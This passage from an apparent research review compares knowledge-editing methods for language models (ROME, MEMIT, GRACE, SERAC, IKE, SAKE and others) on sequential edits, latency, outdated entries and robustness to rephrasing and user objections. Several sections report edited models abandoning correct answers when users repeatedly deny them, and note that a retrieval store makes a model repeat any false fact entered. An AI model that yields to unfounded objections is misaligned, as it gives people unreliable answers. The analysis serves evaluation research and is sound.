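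None of this accounts for a gap as large as 90% against 35%. The evidence that SCR leaves other answers unchanged is weaker. On the DeepSeek model, SCR scored 15.5% on unrelated questions, the same as the unedited model, but that test counts only correct answers and can't detect one wrong answer replacing another. In a stricter check, SCR reproduced the original output exactly for 46.0% of unrelated questions after sequential edits, compared with 100% for GRACE and 1.3% for AlphaEdit. Some of the changes may be only in wording. But SCR's figure was 64.7% after a single edit, so storing more edits seems to affect more unrelated questions.

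### As edits accumulate

Ren and colleagues also tracked success on edited zsRE questions as the number of edits to Llama-3.1 grew:

| Number of edits | ROME | MEMIT | MEND | AlphaEdit | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 74% | 0% | 83% | 97% |
| 500 | 2% | 71% | 0% | 80% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 74% | 85% |
| Full dataset | 0% | 0% | 0% | 69% | 84% |

Fine-tuning did no better than ROME. On Llama-2-13B, AdaLoRA fell from 58.8% after one edit to zero after the full dataset. On Qwen3-14B, GRACE scored 58.3% after one edit and 58.8% after all of them. SERAC's success barely changed up to 75 edits, the most that Mitchell and colleagues tried, and the order of edits doesn't matter because SERAC stores each one as a separate entry in a list.

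SCR lost 13 points between 10 edits and the full dataset, nearly as many as AlphaEdit. SCR never changes the model's weights, so the loss probably occurs because the stored facts compete with each other, although each row also tests a different set of questions. This loss is easier to repair, since a better retriever could recover it and deleting a stored sentence undoes an edit. The losses in ROME and MEND come from damage to the model itself. The DeepSeek model averaged 53.5% on five mathematics tests before editing. Its average fell to 50.7% after 10 ROME edits and to zero after 100, and it fell to zero within 10 MEND edits. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, it was 53.1%.

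Retrieval can't help a model that weight edits have damaged this badly. When Ren and colleagues added SCR to a Llama-3.1 model with 10 ROME edits, it correctly answered 84% of the questions about edited facts. With 100 ROME edits it answered none correctly, because the model could no longer use a fact given in its context. On the full dataset, SCR scored 81.9% with a model edited by AlphaEdit, slightly less than the 84.4% it scored with the unedited model.

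### A geometric explanation of the damage

Ren and colleagues trace this damage to the shape of the model's hidden states. They collect a layer's hidden states for n = 100,000 prompts and compute the principal directions, which are perpendicular axes ordered by how much the states vary along them. Along direction k, a state typically differs from the average by σₖ/√n, where σₖ is the singular value for that direction. If an edit shifts the hidden state by cₖ in that direction, the shift relative to the usual variation is

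Rₖ = √n · |cₖ| / σₖ

In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value is about 4,900 and the smallest about 0.00004. A hypothetical shift of 0.001 would be 0.006% of the usual variation along the widest direction but about 8,000 times the usual variation along the narrowest. If many edits push in the same direction, their shifts add up and Rₖ grows in proportion to the number of edits.

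The argument rests on three stated assumptions. The first is that hidden states have very narrow directions, which Ren and colleagues confirmed in several models. The second is that a single edit is small enough for a linear approximation. The third is that the principal directions stay roughly fixed from one edit to the next, but this soon stops being true. After 20 ROME edits to Llama-3.1, even the ten widest directions had mostly lost their alignment with the originals. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that the real damage is worse than their formula predicts. They describe the framework as a falsifiable hypothesis and don't rule out weight editing under careful constraints.

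Their evidence that large values of Rₖ cause the failures is weak. Across stages of sequential editing, Rₖ had a rank correlation with success on edited questions of −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME, but only −0.20 for AlphaEdit. Both Rₖ and the damage grow with the number of edits, so they would correlate strongly even if neither caused the other. Rₖ is also a poor guide to which editors do more damage. On Llama-3.1, a single AlphaEdit edit pushed Rₖ above 1 in more than 99.9% of directions in each layer reported, while a MEND edit did so in at most 0.34%. Yet MEND destroyed the model within 10 edits, whereas AlphaEdit had not done so after more than 1,000. Narrow directions may carry little information that the model uses.

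### Cost in time

SCR adds facts much faster than weight editors do but takes longer to answer each question. On Llama-3.1, the weight editor AlphaEdit needed 14.1 seconds per edit and 0.83 seconds per question. SCR added a fact almost instantly but needed 1.75 seconds per question with 1,000 facts in the store. Making 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit would therefore take nearly four hours, and SCR's extra 0.92 seconds per question would add up to the same time after about 15,000 questions. A busy chatbot would reach that number quickly, and the delay applies to every question, including those unrelated to any edit.

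The memory editors take less time to run. *Aging with GRACE* reports that answers took 1.32 times as long with the editor on a small T5 model, and that this ratio stayed constant as the table grew to about 4,500 keys. On a larger T5, SERAC raised the time for an unrelated question from 87 to 92 milliseconds. Questions about an edit took 31 milliseconds, because the helper model that answered them was smaller than the T5.

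### False, outdated and competing entries

In the SCR comparisons, the store holds one entry per fact, and the correct response is always to follow it. A store in real use would also contain mistakes and old versions. Both datasets consist of false edits, so SCR's high scores show that the model will usually repeat a false fact if someone enters one. SCR's relevance check covers only whether a fact fits the question, and neither of its prompts instructs the model to check whether the fact is true or when it was added.

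Facts that change twice are a problem for all three editors. If the store has entries naming two successive chief scientists of OpenAI, both fit the question equally well, and SCR has no rule for preferring the later one. SERAC's classifier would also give the two entries nearly the same probability. In GRACE, a second edit to exactly the same question with a different answer is at distance zero from the first. The published rule sets both radii to half that distance, so, taken literally, it never finds either edit again. An operator can avoid this by deleting the old entry, but only after noticing that the two concern the same fact.

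In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested how well models answer questions when the prompt contains both the old and new versions of a fact. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, so that Bình Dương, for example, became part of Ho Chi Minh City. Phan and Nguyen gave models passages from before and after the reform and asked 1,262 questions. Small models with no knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers to 14% to 30% of the questions, compared with 0% to 5% for five models with that knowledge. The five also differed from the small models in size or provider, so knowledge of the reform may not explain the whole gap. Still, models that lack knowledge of a change are the ones that need an external store, and in this test they were worse at telling old passages from new ones.

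The passages went straight into the prompt, so all these errors come from how the models used the passages, not from retrieval. A retriever that returned only the old passage would cause further errors. Phan and Nguyen also cite Ouyang and colleagues (2025), who found that outdated documents in a retrieval store distract models from current information, and Özer and Yıldız (2025), who found that several versions of a fact in one prompt mislead models.

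## Six editors tested with rephrased questions, added text and doubt

In 2024, Ma and colleagues tested weight editors, a memory editor and in-context editing with the same rewordings, distractors and objections, which none of the comparisons described so far does. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama-2, took 2,000 facts each from CounterFact and zsRE, made one edit at a time, and scored the text the edited model wrote. A version of their paper also appeared as *Is it Possible to Edit Large Language Models Robustly?* (2024).

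Five of the editors are familiar: ROME, MEMIT, MEND, SERAC and IKE. The sixth, KN, looks for the individual neurons that hold a fact and changes them. After KN's edits, the model gave the new answer to only 2.3% of direct CounterFact questions, so KN hardly edited the model. Its results are still useful because they show roughly how an unedited model responds to the same prompts.

### The prompts

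One CounterFact edit changes the language of the Dehkhoda Dictionary, a large Iranian reference work, from Persian to Russian. The direct prompt is "The language of Dehkhoda Dictionary is". CounterFact's own paraphrase is "Dehkhoda Dictionary was written in", preceded by an unrelated sentence about something built in 1917.

Ma and colleagues put four kinds of text before the question:

- a related passage of about 300 words, taken from the dictionary's Wikipedia article with the word "Persian" removed
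- a noisy passage, which is the same text after a biography of Manuel Roxas, a president of the Philippines
- a dialogue of three to five exchanges about the dictionary, written by a language model
- a noisy dialogue, in which someone looking for a cheap hotel interrupts the discussion of the dictionary

This text precedes the direct prompt, a version with a pronoun ("The language of it is") or a fill-in-the-blank question. A language model made the fill-in-the-blank question by expanding the prompt into a longer sentence, in which the dictionary "utilizes the __ language as its primary mode of communication". A solved example about the guitarist Tony Iommi comes first.

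Both doubting prompts begin with the edited fact, as if the model had just stated it. In the first, the user says this can't be right, insists that the answer is something else and asks the model to rethink. In the second, the user is "pretty sure" that the language is Persian and asks for confirmation. After supplying a reply in which the model agrees and apologizes, the prompt asks for the language again.

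### Results on CounterFact

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-chat. The first number in each cell is the share of outputs with the new answer, and the second is the share with the original answer.

| Editor | Direct | Paraphrase | Fill-in-the-blank | Related passage | Related passage, pronoun | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.9% | 74.7% / 2.2% | 66.7% / 8.1% | 55.7% / 26.3% | 21.3% / 34.9% | 16.9% / 40.7% |
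| MEMIT | 99.9% | 78.2% / 2.0% | 73.4% / 5.5% | 81.2% / 14.5% | 39.6% / 27.3% | 24.2% / 33.9% |
| MEND | 55.6% | 9.6% / 26.5% | 2.5% / 45.3% | 13.7% / 42.7% | 10.7% / 37.7% | 9.8% / 30.6% |
| SERAC | 100.0% | 97.9% / 9.8% | 1.4% / 28.6% | 70.9% / 9.8% | 5.3% / 43.4% | 9.0% / 40.8% |
| IKE | 99.7% | 98.0% / 1.3% | 97.8% / 16.8% | 93.2% / 8.2% | 83.5% / 8.7% | 1.3% / 49.3% |

IKE did best on every reworded question and with every kind of added text in the table, because the model can read the new fact in the prompt however the question is worded. It did worst under doubt. Its scores of 1.3% and 49.3% are almost the same as KN's 0.8% and 49.1%, so after the objections the model did about as well as it would have without an edit.

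IKE can fail even before anyone objects to its answer. On zsRE it gave the new answer to only 33.0% of fill-in-the-blank questions that followed a noisy passage. It may also fail when a question uses another name for the subject. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, made 120 edits about well-known subjects to Llama-2-7B. IKE succeeded on 93% of the edited prompts but on only 5% of questions that used an alias, compared with 73% for ROME and 79% for MEMIT. IKE's prompt includes demonstrations that keep an old answer, and these may lead the model to treat an unfamiliar name as a different subject.

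ROME and MEMIT lost most of their edits when a pronoun replaced the subject. Their edits act where the model reads the end of the subject's name, and "The language of it is" doesn't contain the name. The model has to carry the new answer over from where the passage mentions the subject, in a sentence about something else. MEMIT did much better than ROME when a related passage came before the direct prompt, perhaps because it spreads its change over five layers. But on the 13B model the two scored nearly the same, at 55.9% and 53.9%.

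MEND failed on nearly half the direct prompts, so many of its successful edits probably succeeded only narrowly. Expressing doubt lowered its score about as much as paraphrasing the prompt did.

SERAC's results depend on whether its classifier matches the question to the edit. It matched paraphrases well. SERAC also cuts long inputs from the left, which keeps the final question and helps explain its 70.9% score with a related passage. When that question uses a pronoun, it no longer identifies the subject. The original answer then appeared in 43.4% of outputs, compared with 43.3% for KN, so the unedited model was probably answering. Ma and colleagues also blame the classifier for the 1.4% score on fill-in-the-blank questions. This may not fully explain the result, because SERAC gave the original answer less often there than KN did (28.6% against 47.2%). Some questions may have reached SERAC's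 helper model, which has only 160 million parameters and may have been unable to fill in blanks.

In a smaller test with 1,000 facts, the fine-tuning editor FT-M succeeded on 70.5% of paraphrases, 90.6% of questions after a related passage and 85.7% of questions with a pronoun. Its edits aren't tied to the last token of the subject's name, which would explain its lead over ROME on pronouns. But Ma and colleagues give no locality figures for FT-M, and an editor that makes "Russian" more likely everywhere would also do well on these questions. Under doubt, FT-M scored 7.1%.

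### Conversations about related facts

After each of 50 successful MEMIT edits to Llama-2-7B-chat, Ma and colleagues also had GPT-4 question the model for up to five turns. They told GPT-4 to ask about neighbouring facts without giving the answer away. One edit made Richard Dawkins the author of the Stephen King novel *Misery*, and the questions led the model to recall that Dawkins is a biologist.

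The model returned to the original answer in 38% of the conversations. In another 22%, it took back the new answer without settling on either one. It made obviously false statements in 78% of all the conversations, including that the United Kingdom borders China.

These figures probably overstate the effect of related questions alone. GPT-4 had instructions to end by asking the model to choose between the new and original answers, which brings the original answer into the conversation. The paper also gives no rate of false statements for the unedited model, only one example of it keeping to the correct answer.

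### What the doubt score measures

An output counts as a success if its first sentence contains the new answer. Ma and colleagues discard everything after words such as "not" and "instead of" before checking for the original answer, so that "Russian, not Persian" doesn't count as reversion. Taken literally, though, these rules also count "The Eiffel Tower is not in New York but in Paris" as a success with no reversion, although the model gives the original answer, Paris.

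The two rates don't have to add up to 100%. IKE's rates on fill-in-the-blank questions add up to 114.6%, so at least 14.6% of those outputs contained both answers. Under doubt they add up to 50.6%, so about half the outputs contained neither. This affects how to read the results for the larger model and for zsRE, where weight edits seem to withstand doubt much better:

| Editor | Dataset and model | New answer | Original answer | Neither, at least |
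|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | CounterFact, 7B | 16.9% | 40.7% | 42.4% |
| ROME | CounterFact, 13B | 44.8% | 42.9% | 12.3% |
| ROME | zsRE, 7B | 40.1% | 37.8% | 22.1% |
| MEMIT | CounterFact, 7B | 24.2% | 33.9% | 41.9% |
| MEMIT | CounterFact, 13B | 58.7% | 39.1% | 2.2% |
| MEMIT | zsRE, 7B | 47.3% | 35.2% | 17.5% |

The 13B model gave the new answer far more often than the smaller model, but it also gave the original answer slightly more often, so it was no less likely to revert. It mostly gave one of these two answers where the smaller model gave something else. The zsRE results are similar. SERAC and IKE also did better on zsRE than on CounterFact, at 20.0% and 7.4%, with reversion of 46.3% and 47.4%.

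Some of the successes may be copying. Both doubting prompts contain the new answer, so a model can score a success by repeating its input, even without an edit. ROME's results on zsRE suggest copying, because the edited model gave the new answer to 40.1% of the prompts that denied the edit but to only 20.9% of questions after a related passage, which doesn't contain the new answer.

The second prompt is a poor test of whether a user could talk the model out of an edit, because the experimenters wrote the model's concession for it, and "Persian" is the answer consistent with that concession. Ma and colleagues report one figure for both prompts and don't explain how they combined the results. If they averaged them, a reversion rate near 50%, such as IKE's, could mean that the second prompt nearly always brought back the original answer and the first hardly ever did.

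CounterFact's edits are also false, so the user who objects is right. To test true edits, Ma and colleagues edited facts that changed between April 2021 and April 2023 into GPT-J, an older model without chat training. When the user wrongly doubted these edits, ROME kept the new answer in 46.3% of cases, MEMIT in 42.7% and IKE in 2.1%. IKE had scored 94.8% on direct prompts and 96.9% after a related passage. Its weakness therefore doesn't depend on the edit being false, or on training that makes chat models agree with their users.

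### What IKE's prompt still contained

IKE's score under doubt would mean little if the prompt no longer contained the new fact when the model received the objection. Ma and colleagues say in their appendix that they used 16 demonstrations per edit, half as many as Zheng and colleagues used, but not whether they kept the line stating the new fact. In the format Zheng and colleagues designed, the question follows that line, so the objection would normally come after it.

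An in-context edit evidently fails these tests even when the new fact is certainly in the prompt. In *SAKE*, Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025) later reused the two prompts on 150 CounterFact edits, placing "Imagine that" and the new fact directly before each prompt. Llama-2-7B gave the new answer 0.0% of the time after the first objection and 4.0% after the second. GPT-2 XL gave it 4.0% and 3.3% of the time. The objection is the more recent of two conflicting statements, and IKE's demonstrations don't help because they show how to apply a new fact or leave an old one alone, but not how to respond to someone who denies the new fact.

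Cao and colleagues tried both objections on IKE and three weight editors, using 120 CounterFact edits. The table gives the share of outputs with the new answer.

| Editor | Llama-2-7B, first objection | Llama-2-7B, second objection | GPT-2 XL, first objection | GPT-2 XL, second objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 66% | 17% | 3% |
| ROME | 3% | 41% | 36% | 7% |
| MEMIT | 12% | 54% | 25% | 3% |
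| IKE | 0% | 5% | 6% | 1% |

The second objection names the original answer and supplies the wording of a concession, but on Llama-2 it did less harm to weight edits than the first objection. Scialanga and colleagues found the same with ROME (1.3% and 23.3%). Llama-2 may treat "something else" as an instruction to avoid the new answer.

An error in the second prompt may also explain this pattern. In Scialanga and colleagues' appendix, that prompt contains the sentence about the Dehkhoda Dictionary whatever fact is being edited. If they ran it as printed, a user objecting to an edit about Michael Jordan's sport would have insisted that the language of the dictionary is basketball. This wouldn't contradict the edit, so the second objection would look weaker than it is. But the error may be only in the appendix, and it wouldn't explain the opposite pattern on GPT-2 XL.

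### Naming the original answer without denying the edit

Added text can bring back the original answer even without an objection. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and put one of three prefixes before the edited prompt: an encyclopedia summary of the original answer, the original answer repeated, or a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" The model reverted in 55.0%, 61.7% and 38.4% of cases, respectively, after ROME edits, and in 72.5%, 68.2% and 34.5% after AlphaEdit edits. Xie and colleagues built the dataset from cases that had already shown this failure, so these rates are not estimates for edits in general.

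To locate the cause, they ran the edited model with and without a prefix and copied hidden states from one run into the other. With a prefix, the new answer built up more slowly at the subject's last token, mainly in layers 5 to 15, but it still ranked above the original answer there. The ranking reversed later, when attention layers brought the original answer to the end of the prompt. ROME and MEMIT change earlier feed-forward layers, not those attention layers. This fits Ma and colleagues' view that an edit suppresses the original answer without erasing it.

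### Popular facts

A fact that appears often in a model's training data should leave a stronger original answer for the model to return to. Ma and colleagues compared ROME and MEMIT edits of facts at different levels of popularity, which they measured in three ways: the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, the number of links the subject has in Wikidata, and the number of two-step Wikidata paths between the subject and the object.

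Success on direct prompts fell slightly as popularity rose, but success on paraphrases fell much more. ROME ended up about 14 points below its average and MEMIT about 11 when popularity was measured by page views. The gaps were 21 and 13 points by number of links, and 9 and 7 by two-step paths. The earlier arithmetic of margins would predict this, because a paraphrase receives only part of the edit, which may be enough to overcome a weak original answer but not a strong one.

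The benchmarks contain few of these harder cases. Subjects in CounterFact and zsRE often have between 100 and 1,000 page views a month, while those in ordinary question-answering datasets more often have 10,000 to 100,000. The unedited Llama-2-7B-chat completed only 31.8% of CounterFact's direct prompts with the original answer, and 57.0% when the prompts included worked examples. Users ask mostly about better-known subjects, so the paraphrase scores in the main table are probably higher than the editors would achieve in ordinary use.

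However, page views only indirectly measure what was in a model's training data, and for most kinds of fact their correlation with the model's recall was only 0.1 to 0.3. *LMEnt* (2025) counted how often the subject and each answer appeared together in the models' pretraining data. In-context edits such as "The capital of France is Rome" succeeded most often when the subject had rarely appeared with its original answer. How often it had appeared with the new answer mattered less. In-context edits therefore also work less well on well-established facts, as Jeripity Venkata's results for famous subjects suggest.

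*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a related vulnerability after LoRA fine-tuning. It measures popularity by the number of links to a fact's object, so for the Eiffel Tower's location it would count links to Paris. This count doesn't measure how often the whole fact appears in training text, and the type of relation may explain part of the effect.

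### Repairs for ROME

Ma and colleagues tried several repairs on 1,000 ROME edits. One changes the edit by adding passages and dialogues of up to 100 tokens to the short random texts that ROME uses to compute its key and value. In the others, the model restates what the question asks for as a plain prompt before answering, either always or only when the question contains a pronoun.

| Prompt | ROME alone | Longer texts during editing | Edited model restates the question | GLM-4 restates the question | Edited model resolves the pronoun |
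|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in-the-blank | 67.0% | 70.6% | 41.7% | 70.4% | 66.7% |
| Related passage | 55.6% | 71.8% | 62.1% | 74.0% | 62.6% |
| Related passage, pronoun | 21.0% | 29.0% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 36.8% |
| Doubt | 16.9% | 13.5% | 75.5% | 51.3% | 16.9% |

Longer texts helped with passages but slightly lowered the score under doubt. Park and colleagues later extended this approach in CoRE. Restating the question helped more because it puts the subject's name and the original edit's wording back at the end of the prompt, where ROME works best. The edited model was bad at restating fill-in-the-blank questions. GLM-4, a separate unedited model, did better on everything except doubt.

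The jump from 16.9% to 75.5% under doubt is less impressive than it looks, because one of the three worked examples in the instructions for restating questions is the first doubting prompt, with the plain question as its solution. The model had already seen how to remove an objection in exactly those words. The method would also remove a justified correction. For IKE, Ma and colleagues suggest detecting doubtful questions, but they report no test of this.

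### SAKE and steering the model's hidden states

Scialanga and colleagues built SAKE (Steering Activations for Knowledge Editing) partly to withstand these objections. It leaves the weights alone and changes the hidden state in the last layer, just before the model picks its next word. To prepare an edit, SAKE works as follows:

1. A language model writes about 100 paraphrases of the edited prompt.
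2. The unedited model reads each paraphrase by itself, and SAKE records the last hidden state. These are the source states.
3. The model reads the paraphrases again, this time after a sentence that states the new fact and an instruction not to mention the original answer. These are the target states.
4. SAKE computes a map that moves the source states onto the target states.

The map is m(h) = Ah + b, where

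A = Σₛ^(−1/2) (Σₛ^(1/2) Σₜ Σₛ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σₛ^(−1/2) and b = μₜ − Aμₛ

Here μₛ and μₜ are the averages of the source and target states, and Σₛ and Σₜ are their covariance matrices, which describe how the states spread around those averages. In one dimension, A is the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. If the source states have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the target states have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, then A = 0.5 and b = 4. A state of 3, one standard deviation above the source average, moves to 5.5, one standard deviation above the target average.

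SAKE compares each incoming question with the centre of the stored paraphrases and applies the map only if the distance is below a threshold. This makes it similar to a memory editor such as GRACE, but with many wordings for each edit instead of one. On 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-2-7B, SAKE succeeded on 82.0% of paraphrases and preserved 85.6% of neighbouring answers, compared with 68.2% and 93.5% for ROME. When Scialanga and colleagues shifted only the average and left the spread unchanged, SAKE's success on paraphrases fell to 40.7%.

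On Llama-2-7B, SAKE kept the new answer in 92.0% and 98.7% of cases under the two objections. On GPT-2 XL, it did so in 98.7% of cases under both. This is probably mostly because SAKE replaces the model's final hidden state after the model has read the objection, so the objection has little chance to affect the answer. Results for ActAdd, a simpler steering method that adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, support this explanation. On Llama-2-7B, ActAdd succeeded on only 33.7% of paraphrases but kept 82.7% and 98.0% of its edits under the objections.

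Cao and colleagues extended the idea in an editor called MEGA. They first found that attention in the middle and later layers contributes most to an edited model's new answer, whether the edit comes from ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning or IKE. MEGA steers the hidden states in those layers. On Llama-2-7B, it succeeded on 91% of paraphrases and kept 100% and 97% of its edits under the two objections. They tested 120 single edits and chose the range of layers separately for each model and dataset.

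This resistance also makes a wrong or outdated edit hard to correct in a steered model, because someone has to delete the stored map first. The objections are also easy for SAKE to detect, because they repeat the edited prompt word for word. Scialanga and colleagues did not test SAKE on the long passages, pronouns and fill-in-the-blank questions that SERAC's classifier failed on, although SAKE's distance threshold serves the same purpose as that classifier.

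## Seven editors told repeatedly that they are wrong

Ma and colleagues mostly tested false edits and objected only briefly. Huang and colleagues repeated the objection for up to ten turns in their benchmark, HalluEditBench, which appeared in October 2024 and at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They made edits only where the model had answered wrongly, so a successful edit should make the answer true, and a user who calls it wrong should be mistaken.

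### Facts the models got wrong

Older datasets were built without checking what the model answers before the edit. Llama-2-7B already gave the target answer to 37% of zsRE questions, 47% of questions about recent Wikidata facts and 61% of questions from WikiBio, a set of biographies. After FT-M or LoRA edits, it scored about 100% on all three, but that score includes the questions it could already answer.

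To avoid this, Huang and colleagues collected 143,557 triples from Wikidata, covering 26 topics. They removed cases with several correct objects, such as the countries with which Canada has diplomatic relations, and turned the rest into questions. Of the three chat models tested, Llama-2-7B answered 12,619 questions wrongly, Llama-3-8B 13,210 and Mistral-7B (version 0.3) 14,366. The benchmark uses a sample of about 2,000 errors per model, so each model scores zero on its questions before editing.

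Some of these errors may not be errors. In one published example, Llama-3 named Bill Ford as chairperson of Ford Motor Company, and the edit changed this to William Clay Ford. Bill Ford is William Clay Ford Jr., the company's executive chair. In another, the model gave Leonardo da Vinci's birthplace as Vinci, and the edit changed it to Anchiano, a hamlet in Vinci. Such cases also produce bad test questions, since the benchmark counts the edited model's answer as correct if it denies that Bill Ford chairs the company.

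### Five question formats

The seven editors are FT-L, FT-M, LoRA, ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and plain in-context editing, without IKE's demonstrations.

GRACE generally did best on the edited question itself, followed by in-context editing, LoRA, ROME, MEMIT, FT-M and FT-L. FT-M scored only about 60% on Llama-2 and Mistral. Yang and colleagues attributed similar shortfalls largely to scoring, but HalluEditBench also changes which facts the editors must correct.

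GPT-4o then wrote further questions about each fact, and Huang and colleagues checked them by hand. For the edit that makes Jakub Pachocki chief scientist of OpenAI in place of Ilya Sutskever, the five formats are:

| Format | Question | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | Who acts as the chief scientist of OpenAI? | Jakub Pachocki |
| Yes-or-no, new answer | Is Jakub Pachocki the chief scientist? | Yes |
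| Yes-or-no, original answer | Is Ilya Sutskever the chief scientist? | No |
| Multiple choice | Which of these people is the chief scientist? | The letter for Pachocki |
| Reversed | Of which company is Pachocki the chief scientist? | OpenAI |

The unedited models got some of these questions right. A model that names Sutskever when asked an open question may still pick Pachocki from a list. An editor therefore has to beat the unedited model's score on each format, and only in-context editing clearly did so. The other editors brought small gains at best. FT-L and LoRA scored below the unedited model on some formats, and GRACE scored clearly below it on all five.

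GRACE oddly scored lower than the unedited model. If it had only failed to match these questions to its stored keys, the score would have stayed the same, so it must have changed answers that had been right. On a yes-or-no question, for instance, the stored value might make the model write "Jakub Pachocki" when the expected reply is "yes". That wouldn't explain the lower score on rephrased questions, where the name would be correct.

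On Llama-2, GRACE also changed more answers about other attributes of the edited subject, such as who runs OpenAI, than any other editor, but Ren and colleagues had found that it preserved every unrelated answer. The studies probably used different GRACE settings, or questions at very different distances from the stored keys. FT-M and in-context editing did best on this locality test. FT-M preserved about 80% of answers on Mistral and in-context editing about 60% on Llama-3, while the five other editors stayed below 40% on both models.

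### Up to ten denials

After the model answers the edited question, the user replies, "Your answer to the original question is wrong," and asks for a yes or no on whether, for example, Jakub Pachocki is the chief scientist of OpenAI. The user repeats this message for up to ten turns. The robustness score at each turn is the share of edited facts for which the model replies "yes". Unlike the second doubting prompt that Ma and colleagues used, the message never names the original answer.

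Huang and colleagues publish these results as curves, without a table of values. On Llama-2-7B, every editor's score dropped sharply over successive turns. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, ROME and MEMIT stayed almost level and fairly high. In-context editing and GRACE led on the edited question but had low robustness. LoRA was not robust either. Huang and colleagues suggest that editors that leave the weights unchanged may be especially vulnerable to denial, but LoRA changes the weights, so changing them isn't enough to prevent the problem.

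One possible reason for ROME and MEMIT's advantage is that their edits act at the subject's name. Every denial includes "OpenAI", so the edit supplies the new answer again just before the model replies. With in-context editing, the new fact appears once at the start of the conversation, and each turn adds another contradiction after it.

However, the score at turn zero is the success rate on the open question, while the scores from turn one onward come from a yes-or-no question. A fall between the two can therefore come from the change of format as well as from the denial. GRACE did badly on yes-or-no questions even when nobody had objected, and LoRA did worse on some of the five formats, so their curves are weak evidence that the denial made the model abandon the edit. In-context editing handled the formats well, so its fall is more likely to come from the denial. IKE's poor result in the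 single-turn doubt test also fits this explanation.

### What a "yes" can mean

A model that replied "yes" to every question would get a perfect robustness score without any edit. A general tendency to say "yes" can't fully explain the flat curves on Llama-3 and Mistral, because in-context editing and GRACE scored low on the same two models. But an edit could make a model more likely to affirm the new answer, whatever the user has said.

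Some evidence suggests that closed-form edits do this. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine closed-form editors, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, with 2,000 edits per dataset. One edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They then gave the edited model both the normal prompt and one ending in "is not", which it shouldn't complete with "English". On CounterFact, Llama-3-8B-Instruct edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 98.2% of normal prompts and 69.4% of negated ones. Even when the edit stated that the language "is not English", the model completed 81.5% of normal prompts with the answer that the edit had negated.

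Liu and colleagues conclude that the edit links the subject to the new answer, largely regardless of the words between them. If so, ROME and MEMIT may withstand denials because the edit is insensitive to what the user says, even when the user is right. Liu and colleagues describe this as a collapse of every editor on all four datasets, but their results are more mixed. On false Wikidata facts, the nine editors gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of negated prompts with Llama-3.

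A second test in the same paper makes it less likely that edited models simply tend to answer yes. Liu and colleagues asked edited models whether a statement containing the new answer was true or false. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct edited with MEMIT called it true in 37.3% of CounterFact cases, although it gave the new answer to 93.4% of the normal prompts. This test used false edits and a different model, so the result doesn't carry over directly to HalluEditBench, whose edits are mostly true. An unedited Llama-3 might already accept some of those true answers when a yes-or-no question names them, and the robustness score would count those replies as successes for the editor.

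Models can also lean toward "no". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five unedited models questions about legal texts, first with two neutral options and then in yes-or-no form. In English, the yes-or-no form raised the number of negative answers in every model, by 31% to 203%. Llama-3.1-8B chose the negative option for 14% of the neutral questions but answered "no" to 41% of the yes-or-no versions. When the question began with "Do you disagree", four of the five models still said "no" more often than they had chosen the negative option in the neutral version, although "no" now meant agreement. HalluEditBench includes none of these models, and questions about legal texts differ from questions about simple facts. Still, a tendency to answer "no" could lower the curves of all seven editors on a model such as Llama-2, even if every edit were intact.

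Failed edits also distort the scores. Suppose a model always gives way when a user objects, and an editor succeeds on 60 facts out of 100. The model will abandon the 60 correct answers. Its other 40 answers were wrong, so the objection to them is justified. If it then says "yes" to the name the user asks about, it scores 40%. With an editor that succeeds on 95 facts, the same model scores 5%. The better editor looks less robust, although the model is equally compliant in both cases. This may explain part of the poor results under denial for LoRA, in-context editing and GRACE, which had the highest success on the edited question. It can't explain why the scores for ROME and MEMIT stayed high.

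### Controls that would separate these cases

The simplest control is to count only the facts for which the edited model gave the new answer before the first denial. Researchers could also ask the yes-or-no question without an objection to measure how much the format alone changes the score.

To detect a yes-habit, they could vary the name in the question. HalluEditBench already asks about both the new and original answers when it tests formats, but the denial test asks only about the new one. After the same objection, different kinds of model should reply as follows:

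| Name in the question | Keeps the new answer | Says "yes" to everything | Returns to the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakub Pachocki (new) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ilya Sutskever (original) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sam Altman (neither) | No | Yes | No |

Subtracting the "yes" rate for the original answer from the rate for the new one gives a fairer score. In an invented example, one model answers "yes" to 80% of questions about the new answer and 75% of those about the original, while another answers "yes" to 60% and 10%. HalluEditBench would rank the first model higher, but the second distinguishes the two answers much better, with a difference of 50 points rather than 5. The same test should be run on each model's unedited version, since it may already distinguish some of the names.

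The test needs a different control for a model that cannot revise its answers, because such a model would give all the right replies in the first column. *Certainty robustness*, a 2026 benchmark built around the question "Are you sure?", counts both refusing to revise a wrong answer and abandoning a right one as faults. A fair version for edited models would include false or outdated edits. The objection would also need evidence, such as a dated announcement naming Pachocki's successor.

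The score at each turn also doesn't show what happens to individual facts. A steady 50% could mean that the model loses half its edits immediately and keeps the rest through all ten turns, or that it switches between "yes" and "no" on every fact, with half the facts at "yes" at any time. In *On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models* (2023), an unedited model asked to correct its own answers several times in a row sometimes changed a right answer to a wrong one and back again. Reporting the share of facts with a "yes" at all ten turns would distinguish the two cases.

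### How much depends on the model

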